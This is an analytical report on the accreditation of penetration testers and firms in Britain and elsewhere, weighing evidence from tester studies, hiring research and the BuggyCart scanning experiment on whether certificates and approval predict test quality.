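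This bases the judgement largely on the testers, which makes sense if the quality of a test depends mainly on who carries it out. It also means the accreditation can be no more informative than the exams and titles it relies on. The Cyber Scheme has a commercial interest in this approach, since it sells the exams many testers take to prove their competence.

### Who makes British buyers use an approved firm?

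No British statute limits the sale of penetration tests to approved firms. The pressure to get approved comes from the buyer's side, mostly through government policy and the conditions for connecting to shared networks.

Official guidance on testing for the Public Services Network, a shared government network, tells central government bodies to use a testing partner that belongs to CHECK. Other bodies may use Tiger Scheme (another British scheme), CREST or The Cyber Scheme. Under this guidance, *IT Health Check (ITHC)* (February 2022), the council would not have to hire a CHECK firm. However, *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) describes CHECK as mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data, so the council's choice may depend on whether its systems hold such data. Cradduck's employer sells CHECK tests, which is a reason to prefer the official wording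 where the two differ.

The guidance describes CHECK as in place "to guarantee quality", but NCSC tells buyers only that member firms have met its standards and that it samples their work.

The guidance also lets organisations with many devices scan only a sample, as long as it covers at least 10% of them. If an organisation has 1,000 laptops and five of them have a serious fault, a random sample of 100 will miss all five about 59% of the time. Sampling is more useful for faults that affect every machine built in the same way, and a tester who knows how the organisation set up its laptops can choose a much better sample than a random one.

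NCSC is not a party to the contract between a customer and a CHECK firm. If the firm does poor work, the customer has to seek a remedy under that contract, although it can also report the firm to NCSC.

### Red team schemes

Britain has separate arrangements for red team exercises, mainly because they attack live systems over a long period and because financial regulators wanted tests of the banks they supervise. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 for firms important to the financial system. Supervisors decide which firms should be tested and follow each test from planning to the repairs afterwards.

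A CBEST exercise needs two suppliers. A threat intelligence provider studies who would want to attack the bank and how, and a testing provider uses this research to attack the bank's live systems. Both must be accredited for CBEST work, and certified individuals must lead the exercise. The Bank of England has relied on CREST for the accreditation. STAR-FS, a related scheme, uses much the same method, but a financial firm can start the exercise itself, with less involvement from regulators.

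NCSC launched its own red team scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS), on 11 November 2026. Its blog post announcing the scheme documents, *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*, gives the familiar reason that the quality of services on the market "can vary significantly". NCSC assesses providers against its own standard, developed with regulators and lead government departments, according to Chapman (2026), *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*. The scheme is for organisations that already have established controls and monitoring, because an organisation without monitoring would learn little about detection from an exercise.

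Unlike in the CBEST model, CyAS testers do their own reconnaissance and work towards agreed objectives, "rather than being driven by commercially procured threat intelligence", according to an NCSC statement in *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026). NCSC also doesn't want documented attack techniques to constrain testers.

There are good arguments for both designs. A team that follows an intelligence report may spend weeks imitating a known criminal group and never try an unguarded supplier connection that the group hasn't used. A team without such a report may repeat the attacks it knows best, and a regulator will find it harder to compare exercises at two banks. CyAS also depends more on individual testers' skill, so assessing providers matters more. NCSC is running it at first as a "minimum viable product" to test demand and refine its method,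 so there is no record to judge yet.

### Other countries

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms chosen by their regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a form of red team exercise, normally at least every three years. Testers must be reputable, have the necessary expertise and carry professional indemnity insurance. They must also either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.

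The detailed rules of 2025 require external testers to provide at least five references from earlier assignments. The red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience of such work and at least two other testers with two years each. In exceptional cases, a financial firm may hire testers who do not meet these requirements if it takes steps to reduce the risk.

References have an advantage over an exam because they come from people who have bought the service. But the testing firm chooses its own referees, and satisfied clients may not know what the test missed. Experience has a similar weakness. Happe and Cito warn that experienced testers may keep looking in the same places, and this also applies to a manager with five years' practice.

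France's national cyber security agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called PASSI to firms that audit information systems. The qualification covers several activities, including penetration testing and reviews of source code, configuration and system architecture. Assessors examine the firm's procedures and test individual auditors in the activity each one performs. Under French law, ANSSI can order security inspections of operators of vital importance, such as energy and transport companies, and only state services and qualified providers may carry them out.

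Singapore has gone furthest in making requirements compulsory. Since April 2022, anyone selling penetration testing there has needed a licence under the Cybersecurity Act 2018. The maximum penalty for selling without one is a fine of 50,000 Singapore dollars and two years in prison. To get a licence, the applicant and its senior officers must be "fit and proper", which depends largely on matters such as bankruptcy and convictions for dishonesty. Licensees must keep records of their jobs, but the government does not require them to pass a practical exam.

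The United States has no general equivalent. Separate regulators and industry bodies set testing requirements and mostly leave the choice of tester to the buyer. The payment card industry's security standard, which binds businesses through their contracts, requires penetration tests at least once a year. A company may use its own employees if they are qualified and organisationally independent of the system they test. New York's financial regulator accepts a "qualified" internal or external party.

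| Regime | Who is checked | On what | By whom | Is use compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK (UK) | Firm and every tester | Titles, clearance, method, sampled reports | NCSC; licensed bodies for titles | Policy for central government; others vary |
| CREST accreditation | Firm | Procedures, staff, methods, data security | CREST | No, unless a buyer asks for it |
| Accredited Company Programme (UK) | Firm, through its staff | Competence, training, service standards | The Cyber Scheme | No |
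| CyAS (UK) | Firm | Technical and methodological standard | NCSC | No; aimed at critical organisations |
| CBEST (UK) | Firm and lead staff | Accreditation and specialist certificates | CREST, for the Bank of England | In practice, for firms that supervisors select |
| STAR-FS (UK) | Firm and lead staff | Much as for CBEST | CREST | No |
| EU threat-led testing | Firm and assigned team | References, experience, insurance, certificate or code | The financial firm, under regulators' oversight | Yes, for selected financial firms |
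| PASSI (France) | Firm and individual auditors | Procedures and exams | Assessors, for ANSSI | For some inspections of vital operators |
| Licence (Singapore) | Seller and senior officers | Honesty and financial standing | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Yes, for anyone selling the service |
| Payment card standard (mainly private contracts) | The tester | Qualification and independence | The buyer and its assessor | Yes, by contract |

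Singapore's regime is the most widely compulsory but checks skill the least, which may be deliberate. A government that bars someone from a trade has to defend the decision, perhaps in court, and a ban based on a fraud conviction is much easier to defend than one based on an opinion about how well someone tests. Setting a high technical bar for the whole market would also risk a shortage of testers. NCSC can ask for more because a firm that fails to enter CHECK can still sell tests to clients that don't require it.

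None of these regimes bases admission on the share of a system's weaknesses that a firm's testers find. The French exams and the British titles come closest, since they test people on tasks with known answers. But a firm qualifies through its staff, and the people who sat the exams may not be the ones who shaped its methods or decided how many days to spend on a job.

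## Do certificates pick out the better testers?

The most direct evidence on whether certificates identify better testers is mixed. It comes from ten professionals who attacked the same university network in 2025. OSCP holders did no better than the others, but the people with the most certificates of any kind did best. Research on hiring suggests that a practical exam predicts later performance to some extent, though probably less well than buyers of penetration tests assume.

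### How to measure a test

Comparing certificates with performance requires a way to measure performance. In *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*, Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues sorted the industry's measures of success into six groups, covering methods, information gathering, attack generation, the number of findings, their quality, and reporting. They then interviewed 18 student teams from an American penetration testing competition. All 18 discussed how serious their findings were, and 12 mentioned how many they had. The teams also mentioned things a client would never see, such as how well the members got on.

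Results are a better basis for comparing testers than methods, information gathering or attack generation, which describe how testers work, as NCSC's minimum steps do. Researchers can count valid findings and false alarms (reported weaknesses that don't exist). They can also judge how much harm each weakness could do, how well the tester covered the system, and whether the client could understand the report, reproduce the problem and fix it.

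Coverage matters most to the council and is the hardest to measure. Researchers who plant flaws know how many there are, but their target is artificial. On a live network, researchers can only pool all the testers' findings and measure what share of the pool each tester found. This overstates coverage because the pool leaves out flaws that every tester missed.

### What a correlation is worth to a buyer

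Predictive validity is hard to interpret as a bare correlation, so it helps to turn it into a chance. Suppose half of all candidates pass an exam, and both exam marks and job performance follow the usual bell curve. If the correlation between them is r, the chance that a random certificate holder outperforms a random non-holder is

1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2).

At a correlation of 0.3, the holder wins about 64 times in 100. At 0.5, it is about 73 times.

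The table also applies this to the earlier example of council websites. In that example, half of all testers are strong and find a serious weakness nine times in ten, and the other half are weak and find one three times in ten.

| Correlation | Holder beats non-holder | Holder is a strong tester | Holder's clean report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 60% | 25% |
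| 0.5 | 73% | 67% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 9% |

At 0.3, requiring a certificate lowers the chance that a clean report hides a serious weakness from 29% to 25%. That is a small gain for one council, and a certificate is not enough to establish that a tester is good.

The certificate does more to keep out very poor testers. At the same correlation, about 6% of holders are in the worst tenth of all testers, compared with 14% of non-holders. A body like NCSC, which oversees the testing of many systems, may reasonably think this difference justifies an exam, even though no single customer would notice it.

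### Ten professionals on one network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals test the computer science networks of a large research university. The study's main aim was to compare people with AI agents, but the results for the human testers are useful on their own.

The networks had about 8,000 machines and were in regular use, with ordinary defences that included monthly scans for known weaknesses. Seven of the 12 subnetworks were open to the internet, and the other five were reachable only through the university's private connection. Each tester received an identical computer running Kali Linux, an account with a student's permissions and a flat fee of $2,000. They had four days of access and could actively work for up to ten hours, and the researchers recorded their screens and commands.

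Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by adding points for how hard the weakness was to detect, how hard it was to exploit, and how severe it was. Severity points ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. If a tester confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points instead of adding them. A default password on a server's remote management controller earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. An outdated WordPress plugin of medium severity could earn 13 points if the tester exploited it, but only 3.4 if the tester just confirmed it.

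The table sets the scores beside the credentials in the paper's appendix. The testers reported these themselves in a questionnaire.

| Tester | Certificates | Published vulnerabilities | Valid findings | Severity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | OSCP and 7 others | Critical and high; 500,000–1.5 million users | 13 | 44 | 111.4 |
| P2 | 5, no OSCP | High; 10,000–50,000 users | 8 | 45 | 90.0 |
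| P4 | 7, no OSCP | Critical and high; over 1.5 million users | 13 | 64 | 85.8 |
| P5 | OSCP and 2 others | Critical and high; 500,000–1.5 million users | 7 | 41 | 68.4 |
| P3 | OSCP | Medium; over 5,000 users | 7 | 39 | 65.0 |
| P8 | 1, no OSCP | None listed | 4 | 29 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 2, no OSCP | Critical; 500,000–1.5 million users | 5 | 24 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 1, no OSCP | None listed; client work is confidential | 6 | 26 | 39.0 |
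| P6 | OSCP | Critical; over 5,000 users | 3 | 18 | 26.4 |
| P7 | OSCP and 1 other | None listed | 3 | 13 | 25.4 |

All ten testers were professionals with at least one certificate, and each found at least one critical weakness that gave them system or administrator control of a machine. But the best score was more than four times the worst.

Together, the ten testers found 49 different weaknesses. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The most any tester found was 13, or 27% of the total, and the average was 14%. True coverage was lower, because all ten missed some weaknesses. For example, none of them got into an older management controller that still had its default password. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and the testers gave up, although a simple command-line tool would have connected.

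False alarms hardly separated the testers. Of their 71 reports, the researchers rejected one as invalid and one as a duplicate.

The testers were much less reliable about severity. Their ratings matched the researchers' for only 43 of the 69 valid findings. Of the other 26, they rated 19 too low and seven too high. One tester found a directory that exposed the details of 27,000 users and rated it informational, while the researchers rated it critical. A client who fixes problems in order of reported severity could leave that one until last. Lin and colleagues used their own severity ratings to calculate the score, so the testers' rating errors don't affect it.

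The ranking also depends on what the score rewards. P1 and P4 had 13 valid findings each, and P4's scored higher for severity, 64 points to 44. P1 came first overall because its findings were harder to detect and exploit. Nine of P4's 13 were outdated software with known flaws. Lin and colleagues gave less credit for easy findings than a normal penetration test would, since they wanted to measure technical ability. A client might prefer P4's report, because criminals also exploit easy flaws.

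Time spent at the keyboard did not correlate with success. The researchers thought that the top two testers combined automated scanning with thorough manual analysis, and that weaker testers relied on their tools without checking the output. Even P2, who came second, noted a server to investigate later and never went back to it.

### The certificates against the scores

Lin and colleagues did not compare scores by certificate, but their tables contain the data to do so. The five OSCP holders scored 111.4, 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4, averaging 59.3. The other five testers averaged 63.2. The holder scored higher in 11 (44%) of the 25 possible pairings of a holder with a non-holder.

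This is weak evidence against the OSCP. At a correlation of 0.3, the holders should win about 16 of the 25 pairs, but with only five people on each side, chance typically shifts that number by about five in either direction. The result is therefore about equally consistent with a useless certificate and a moderately useful one.

The study also cannot show whether certified testers are better than uncertified ones, which is what a buyer wants to know, because everyone in it held a certificate. Four of the five people without the OSCP held the CRTO, a red team certificate, and the fifth held a web testing certificate from the company that awards the OSCP. None of the ten listed a certificate from CREST or The Cyber Scheme.

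The number of certificates tracks the scores far better. The four people with three or more took the first four places, and the correlation between number and score is 0.86. However, this pattern was found by searching the table after the results were known, and anyone who tries enough ways of counting will find one that fits. The correlation may also have little to do with what the exams test, since someone who sits eight exams probably enjoys the work, practises a lot and has an employer or savings to pay the fees. If buyers began to count certificates, testers would collect more of them, and the number would become a weaker sign of skill.

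Published discoveries are an alternative credential to certificates. A weakness reported in widely used software usually receives a public CVE number, an identifier in a shared catalogue. Seven of the ten testers listed such discoveries, and their scores averaged 70.7. The other three averaged 39.1. Testers with a listed discovery outscored those without one in 18 of the 21 possible pairs.

That makes published discoveries look like a better guide to skill than the OSCP, but the comparison is rough. One of the three without a CVE listing, P10, had found many similar weaknesses for clients under confidentiality agreements, so a missing CVE is weak evidence of the ability of anyone who works mainly for clients. The number of people who use the software is not a reliable guide either. P9, who runs a testing firm, had found a critical flaw in software with at least 500,000 users but came seventh.

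Even the testers' ratings of their own hacking skill, out of ten, correlated with the scores at 0.62. With ten testers, the true correlation could easily be anywhere between about 0 and 0.9.

Other features of the study limit what anyone can conclude from the ranking:

- P1 did a significant amount of reconnaissance on the public part of the network before receiving the computer, which gave the eventual winner a head start. Without P1, the correlation between number of certificates and score falls to 0.76, and the remaining OSCP holders win only 6 of 20 pairs.
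- Each tester did one job on one target. A tester who was unlucky on the day, or whose speciality was something else, would score badly, and a single job cannot separate luck from skill.
- Ten hours is short. Lin and colleagues note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which may favour people who work more slowly but look deeper.
- The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

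Rigorous AppSec (2026), a newsletter on testing applications, goes further, arguing that the table of credentials provides no conclusive evidence of skill. Its writer, a working tester, describes interviewing many candidates who had certificates and CVE numbers but lacked essential knowledge. The writer also points out that a CVE number does not show how much effort or skill the discovery took, and that a competent firm gives each job to a specialist, because a tester who is excellent on web applications may do poorly on a network of 8,000 machines.

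The point about specialists is most useful for the British schemes, which already examine infrastructure and web testing separately. Lin and colleagues studied testers with a mixture of certificates on a broad target, so they couldn't have shown any benefit from matching a tester's specialty to the target.

Rigorous AppSec also complains that most of the findings were of a kind that a commercial scanner detects, and that the testers had only a standard set of free tools. These conditions may have made the task less like a real job, but the exams also supply a fixed machine and concentrate on known weaknesses, so a certificate holder should have been comfortable with both.

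### What salaries show

Lin and colleagues defend their reliance on certificates with surveys of employers. In one, 97% of IT decision-makers said certified staff added value to their organisation, and 22% put that value at $30,000 a year or more. Another source puts OSCP holders' pay at $63,000 to $152,000 a year. They add that the OSCP ranked sixth among the certificates employers wanted most.

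None of this measures how well anyone tests. The salary range can't show that the OSCP raises pay, because it includes no figure for people without it.

A proven pay difference would not show that certified testers are better, either. Rigorous AppSec describes a consultancy market in which clients often cannot judge a test, so they ask for certificates, and firms pay more for staff who have them. In such a market, a certificate that did not predict performance could still raise pay as long as buyers kept asking for it.

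*Certifications in the field of cyber security*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, makes a similar case to job seekers. It says a certificate shows employers that someone is competent, and cites a survey in which certified people could earn up to 15% more. It adds that some employers see the time and money a certificate takes as a sign of commitment. Commitment is a more plausible reason for certificates to carry information, and it fits the scores of the people who held the most certificates, but an expensive exam on almost any subject would also show it.

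### Does experience do any better?

Experience is the obvious alternative to an exam, and several of the schemes already rely on it. Two experiments tested whether more experienced people have better security judgement, though neither involved a full penetration test.

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2013 experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review the source code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate, and according to Allodi and colleagues, those with more years in security tended to find fewer flaws.

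In the 2013 experiment, reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The reviewers may therefore have differed partly in how readily they reported a suspicion. A scheme that ranks people has to count false alarms as well as valid findings. Otherwise it would reward anyone who reports everything and leave the client to sort out the results.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about penetration testers, because these reviewers were developers and had the source code, which testers often don't have. But the researchers knew which vulnerabilities were present, so they could measure what each reviewer missed.

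Allodi and colleagues studied how people rate the severity of a weakness, the skill that Lin's testers showed least consistently. They recruited 73 people: 35 computing students with no security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals. The professionals who described their background included penetration testers, analysts and auditors, and had a median of six years' experience.

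Everyone had 90 minutes to rate 30 real vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. They scored each one with CVSS, the industry's standard scoring system, by answering seven questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and whether the attack depends on a user doing something. The researchers compared their answers with those of the expert group that maintains CVSS.

Security training clearly helped. Depending on the question, the professionals' odds of a wrong answer were 28% to 66% lower than those of the untrained students. But the professionals did significantly better than the security students on only one of the seven questions, which asked whether an attack needs a user's involvement.

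Professionals who considered themselves competent in attack techniques had roughly half the odds of error, or less, on the two questions about how an attack reaches its target and how complex it is. Each additional year of experience lowered the odds of error by 14% on one question and 20% on another, but made no clear difference on the other five. Allodi and colleagues concluded that a description such as "security professional with x years of experience" may be too coarse to match a person to a task.

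This evidence is limited. The professionals had signed up to learn the scoring system, and only 13 of the 19 described their background. Rating a written description is also a small part of a tester's job. Experience may matter more for deciding which part of an unfamiliar system to examine first, or for knowing when a command might crash it. Even so, an employer could not expect better ratings from replacing exams with a minimum number of years of experience.

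### What hiring research suggests

For decades, organisational psychologists have compared job applicants' test scores with their later performance in many occupations. Two kinds of test they have studied resemble the certification exams. A job knowledge test covers facts and methods, like CREST's multiple-choice Practitioner exam. In a work sample test, the candidate does part of the job, as in CREST's practical exams or the OSCP.

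The newest estimates come from a 2022 reanalysis by Sackett and three co-authors. The table takes its figures from StudySmart's *Revisiting selection systems*, study notes on their follow-up paper. The last column uses the earlier formula to compare someone from the top half of the scores with someone from the bottom half.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Top-half scorer beats bottom-half scorer |
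|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 69% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 68% |
| Scored personal history | 0.38 | 67% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 65% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 64% |

If the certificates behave like other tests of their kind, a reasonable guess is that both the multiple-choice and the practical exams correlate with job performance at between 0.3 and 0.4. On these averages, a good knowledge test predicts performance at least as well as a work sample, even though testers tend to trust practical exams and look down on multiple choice. A multiple-choice exam with outdated or trivial questions still won't predict much.

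In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers in the same way. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the American professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, reports that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor of how well people do a job. CREST has piloted a way of awarding professional titles that spares most applicants an interview. It may be saving money by dropping the most informative part of the assessment for those applicants, though this depends on how structured its interviews were.

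Sackett and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, warn employers to look at how much estimates of a selection method's predictive validity vary between studies, as well as at the mean. A work sample that predicts performance well in one job may predict it poorly in another, so an average over many occupations can't show how well work samples predict performance in penetration testing.

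The second difficulty is that employers can usually measure the performance only of people they hired. If they hired those who scored well, the weak scorers are missing from the data, and the test looks less useful than it is. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose an exam has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all candidates, and an employer hires only the half who pass. Among those hired, the correlation between marks and performance will be only about 0.33.

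Researchers used to raise their estimates to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier reviews had corrected too much, because many of the underlying studies tested existing staff whom the employer had not chosen by that test. Their estimates are therefore lower. Other researchers disagree, and think some of the studies needed the corrections that Sackett and colleagues removed.

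Range restriction also affects the ten testers at the university. They were all certified volunteers, and the researchers had picked them partly on their credentials. Even if certificates separated good testers from bad ones well in the whole market, the difference could be hard to see among these ten.

The third difficulty is that most hiring studies measure performance by a supervisor's rating. A supervisor can see whether a tester works quickly, writes clearly and gets on with clients, but usually does not know which weaknesses the tester missed. An exam could therefore correlate fairly well with supervisors' ratings and much less with coverage. The reverse is also possible, since a practical exam with planted flaws measures the ability to find weaknesses more directly than the ability to deal with clients.

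Some testing firms set their own work samples instead of relying on certificates. Silent Signal's *Story of a Pentester Recruitment 2025* (2025) describes a practical challenge that the firm used for nine years, mostly unchanged, to hire 14 testers, from juniors to seniors. The firm considered it much more successful than its previous challenge. But nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed on the job, an extreme case of range restriction, and 14 hires are too few to estimate the correlation between challenge results and job performance.

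### What it would take to find out

A study large enough to answer the question would not be very expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, researchers need about 85 testers if they have the exam marks. If they know only who passed, and half did, they need about 135, because pass/fail results don't distinguish a narrow pass from an excellent one. Lin and colleagues paid each tester $2,000. At that rate, fees would total $170,000 for the smaller study and $270,000 for the larger, plus the cost of building the targets and marking the reports.

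A study of whether certified testers are better would have to include people who failed the exam and people who never took it. Ideally, each tester would attack more than one target, so that one unlucky day does not decide the result, and the researchers would plant flaws of different kinds, including some that no scanner detects. At least one target should have no flaws, so that the researchers can see who reports weaknesses that are not there. Whoever marks the reports should not know which testers are certified.

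Certifying bodies are better placed to study this question because they already hold the exam marks, including those of candidates who failed. NCSC's collection of CHECK reports would be harder to use because it covers only people who qualified, so the correlation between exam marks and performance would understate the value of the exam. NCSC would also have to allow for the possibility that good testers get harder systems, or better-defended ones with less to find.

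A published pass rate would not show whether the exam picks out better testers. If 40% of candidates pass, the exam may be demanding, the candidates badly prepared, or the questions poor. In each case, the correlation between passing and testing ability could be high or zero.

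## Does accrediting the firm make the test better?

Accreditation probably makes a testing firm safer to hire, but there is little evidence that it helps the firm's testers find more flaws. Nobody seems to have compared accredited and unaccredited penetration testing firms by having them attack the same target. The closest study is a 2019 experiment on automated scanning, a simpler service, in which all four approved companies certified an online shop that still had serious flaws.

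### A shop with 35 flaws

Under the payment card industry's security standard, businesses must pass a remote scan every quarter, run by a company on a list of Approved Scanning Vendors. A council founded by the big card companies maintains both the standard and the list. Most online shops are too small to need an auditor's visit, so the scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves are the main checks on them.

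For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the scans by building a working online shop called BuggyCart and planting 35 flaws in it. Six concerned how the shop stored data, which no remote scan can detect. Scanners could in principle detect the other 29, and the council's rules require the shop to fix 26 of those before it can be certified.

The researchers posed as an ordinary customer and ordered scans from six companies. They fixed only what each company insisted on and had the shop scanned again until it passed. Four of the companies were on the council's list, and the other two sold the same service without approval. Some contracts prohibited customers from publishing test results, so the table labels the companies A to F instead of naming them.

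| Company | Approved? | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Found, but not required to be fixed | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| B | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| C and D (same scanning system) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 7 | 20 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 7 | 4 | 25 |

All six companies certified the shop. Seven flaws escaped every scanner, and the council's rules required the shop to fix all seven:

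- The shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.
- The customer and administrator login pages each allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them.
- An attacker could plant a script in a customer's profile that would run in the browser of anyone who viewed it.
- Anyone could guess passwords without limit.
- The shop accepted passwords shorter than eight characters.
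- When the software crashed, it showed visitors technical details.

The scanners did look for at least some of these. They sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to attempts to find flaws such as SQL injection. They then ran four general-purpose website scanners on the seven flaws, and those found only two. Part of the problem was therefore the technology, which a stricter accreditor could not have fixed by insisting on better scans.

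But the companies also let through flaws that they had found. The shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure. Every scanner detected this, but only A and B made the researchers fix it. The others listed it as a low-priority or informational finding and issued the certificate.

A higher price did not mean a better test. C charged twelve times as much as B but left three more flaws in place, and D sold the same scan for a sixth of C's price.

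The approved companies left fewer flaws than the unapproved ones, which is some evidence that approval is useful. But with only three separate approved systems and two unapproved ones, the approved systems would take the top three places one time in ten even if approval made no difference. Rahaman and colleagues did not draw a conclusion from so few companies.

The result also fits an earlier trial of commercial "security seals", badges that a website displays to show that a security company has scanned it. For *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues planted 12 flaws in a test online shop and obtained seals from eight companies. The best company found five of the 11 flaws it claimed to check for, and two companies found none. Three ordinary web scanners did at least as well as the best seal company, so most of the seal companies were not using the best tools on the market.

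### How did the vendors pass the council's own test?

The scanning vendors' poor results are surprising because the council tests vendors' scanning as well as reviewing their paperwork. According to Knowles and colleagues, a vendor must scan systems that the council provides, and requalify every year. This checks results more directly than CHECK's and CREST's assessments of firms, which rely largely on documents and sample reports.

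Rahaman and colleagues shared their paper with the council in 2019. The council passed it to the companies that run its test systems and told the researchers that preventing vendors from gaming the test was a priority, with constantly changing the tests as one way to do it. It also said that its test systems leave out flaws with a severity score below 4 out of 10, but that can't explain the misses, because all seven flaws that escaped every scanner scored above 5.

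Some vendors may have tuned their scanners to the council's test systems, but the experiment can't confirm this. The exposed database suggests a different explanation. A vendor can prove on a test system that its scanner finds such a flaw and then choose not to fail a paying customer for it, which a test of detection alone would miss.

Scanning should be easier to accredit than penetration testing. The same software scans every customer automatically, so the council can examine it once a year and expect similar results all year. A penetration testing firm sends different people to each job, and their work depends on judgement. On a five-tier scale of expertise, Knowles and colleagues place approved card scanning second from the bottom, CREST third and CHECK fourth.

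The experiment does not show that penetration testers miss as much as scanners do. Van Goethem and colleagues also tested nine real websites that displayed a seal by hand, spending at most one working day on each. They found severe weaknesses in seven of the nine, and three of the four shops among them let the researchers order goods at prices they chose themselves. Only nine of the 1,000 owners they asked gave permission, so these sites may not be typical. Even so, a person can notice that a shop accepts a price of one cent, which most of the scanners could not check.

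In one case, Van Goethem and colleagues found a flaw in a shop with a security seal before they had started testing. Their message asking the shop for permission contained a word like "don't", and the apostrophe caused a database error.

### What people in the British market said

The British evidence on firms comes from interviews and is more favourable. Most of the 54 people whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed credited CREST and CHECK with making testing firms more professional. Many firms had adopted ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, to gain approval from one of the schemes. Their satisfaction with the existing bodies was also one reason they opposed a new standard for individual testers.

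Of the 32 people from testing providers, 18 worked for CREST members and ten for CHECK firms, with some probably in both groups, so many were judging schemes to which their own firms belonged. They were much harsher about one another's work, calling competitors' reports "shocking" and "appalling", and only a few saw any consistency.

Most of the inconsistency the interviewees described arose before or after the hands-on testing. Clients complained that some firms scoped jobs by questionnaire and rarely met them. One consultant who bought tests for other organisations said it was often impossible to interact with the testing firm.

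One client was "very impressed" with the reports, while another called some of them "atrocious". Larger clients generally noticed more variation in quality, and small clients were the most satisfied. Large clients tend to have more in-house technical staff who can recognise a poor report. The satisfaction of small clients is therefore weak evidence of good work, and an accreditor that relies on customer feedback should give it little weight.

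Clients also wanted more help with fixing the problems:

- Firms rated severity on different scales, so a client that changed firms could not easily compare one year's results with the next. Providers strongly opposed a compulsory scale, partly because they used their own scales to distinguish themselves from competitors.
- Only seven of the 32 providers said they analysed root causes. Without that, a client may fix one faulty web page and leave the coding habit that produced it.
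- Nine providers included a proof of concept, such as a command the client can run to see the weakness and confirm that it has gone. Most offered a paid retest instead, and one provider called leaving out such details a "business decision".

An accreditor can deal with many of these problems, because they show up in contracts and reports. NCSC's current standard for CHECK has detailed rules on scoping and reporting. But we can't tell from the interviews whether the hands-on testing was any more consistent, because Knowles and colleagues chose to focus on the other parts of the job. Some providers did feel that jobs had become too short to check attack code properly before using it on a client's system.

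CESG, the government body that ran CHECK at the time, reviewed reports and also asked each firm once a year for two examples that best showed its technical ability. Two providers thought CREST should start auditing its members' reports, but Knowles and colleagues expected opposition from other firms, partly because private clients would have to let CREST see confidential results.

### The client pays

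Another problem for accreditation is that the organisation being tested usually chooses and pays the tester. A client that mainly needs a certificate has a good reason to choose the most lenient firm on the approved list, and the firms know this.

In October 2007, Jeremiah Grossman, the chief technology officer of WhiteHat Security, complained publicly that merchants were mostly looking for "the cheapest, lowest-quality provider" and that vendors faced no penalty for missing things. WhiteHat was an approved scanning vendor for card payments, and *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) reports that some of its customers wanted to argue about the severity of its findings because they needed to pass. WhiteHat sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them more easily.

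Grossman had a commercial reason to disparage cheaper competitors, but the account of sending customers elsewhere is more credible because it doesn't flatter WhiteHat. Rich Mogull, an independent consultant, gave Vaas a similar description of merchants who threatened to leave a vendor that was too tough. Mogull also pointed out that vendors could sell products to fix the problems they found, which gave them an incentive to find too many. Still, he thought the card rules were improving security, since large retailers had begun to encrypt data that they used to leave unprotected.

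The council's general manager, Bob Russo, replied that vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools. He also said that the council did not investigate breaches, so would not find out whether an assessor had wrongly passed the merchant.

A council spokesperson told Vaas that no organisation compliant with the standard had ever suffered a breach. The example was CardSystems, a payment processor whose breach exposed the data of 40 million cardholders. CardSystems said that an independent assessor had audited it in 2003 and that Visa had approved it in 2004. The spokesperson answered that CardSystems was not compliant because it had been storing data that the standard prohibited. By this reasoning, nearly any breach can count as proof that the victim was not compliant, even if it had been certified, and a council that reasons this way will learn nothing from breaches about the quality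 of its assessors.

BuggyCart is the best evidence that Grossman's complaint was still justified twelve years later. Companies C, D, E and F each found an exposed database and certified the shop anyway. The experiment can't show why, and careless settings are as possible an explanation as a wish to please customers.

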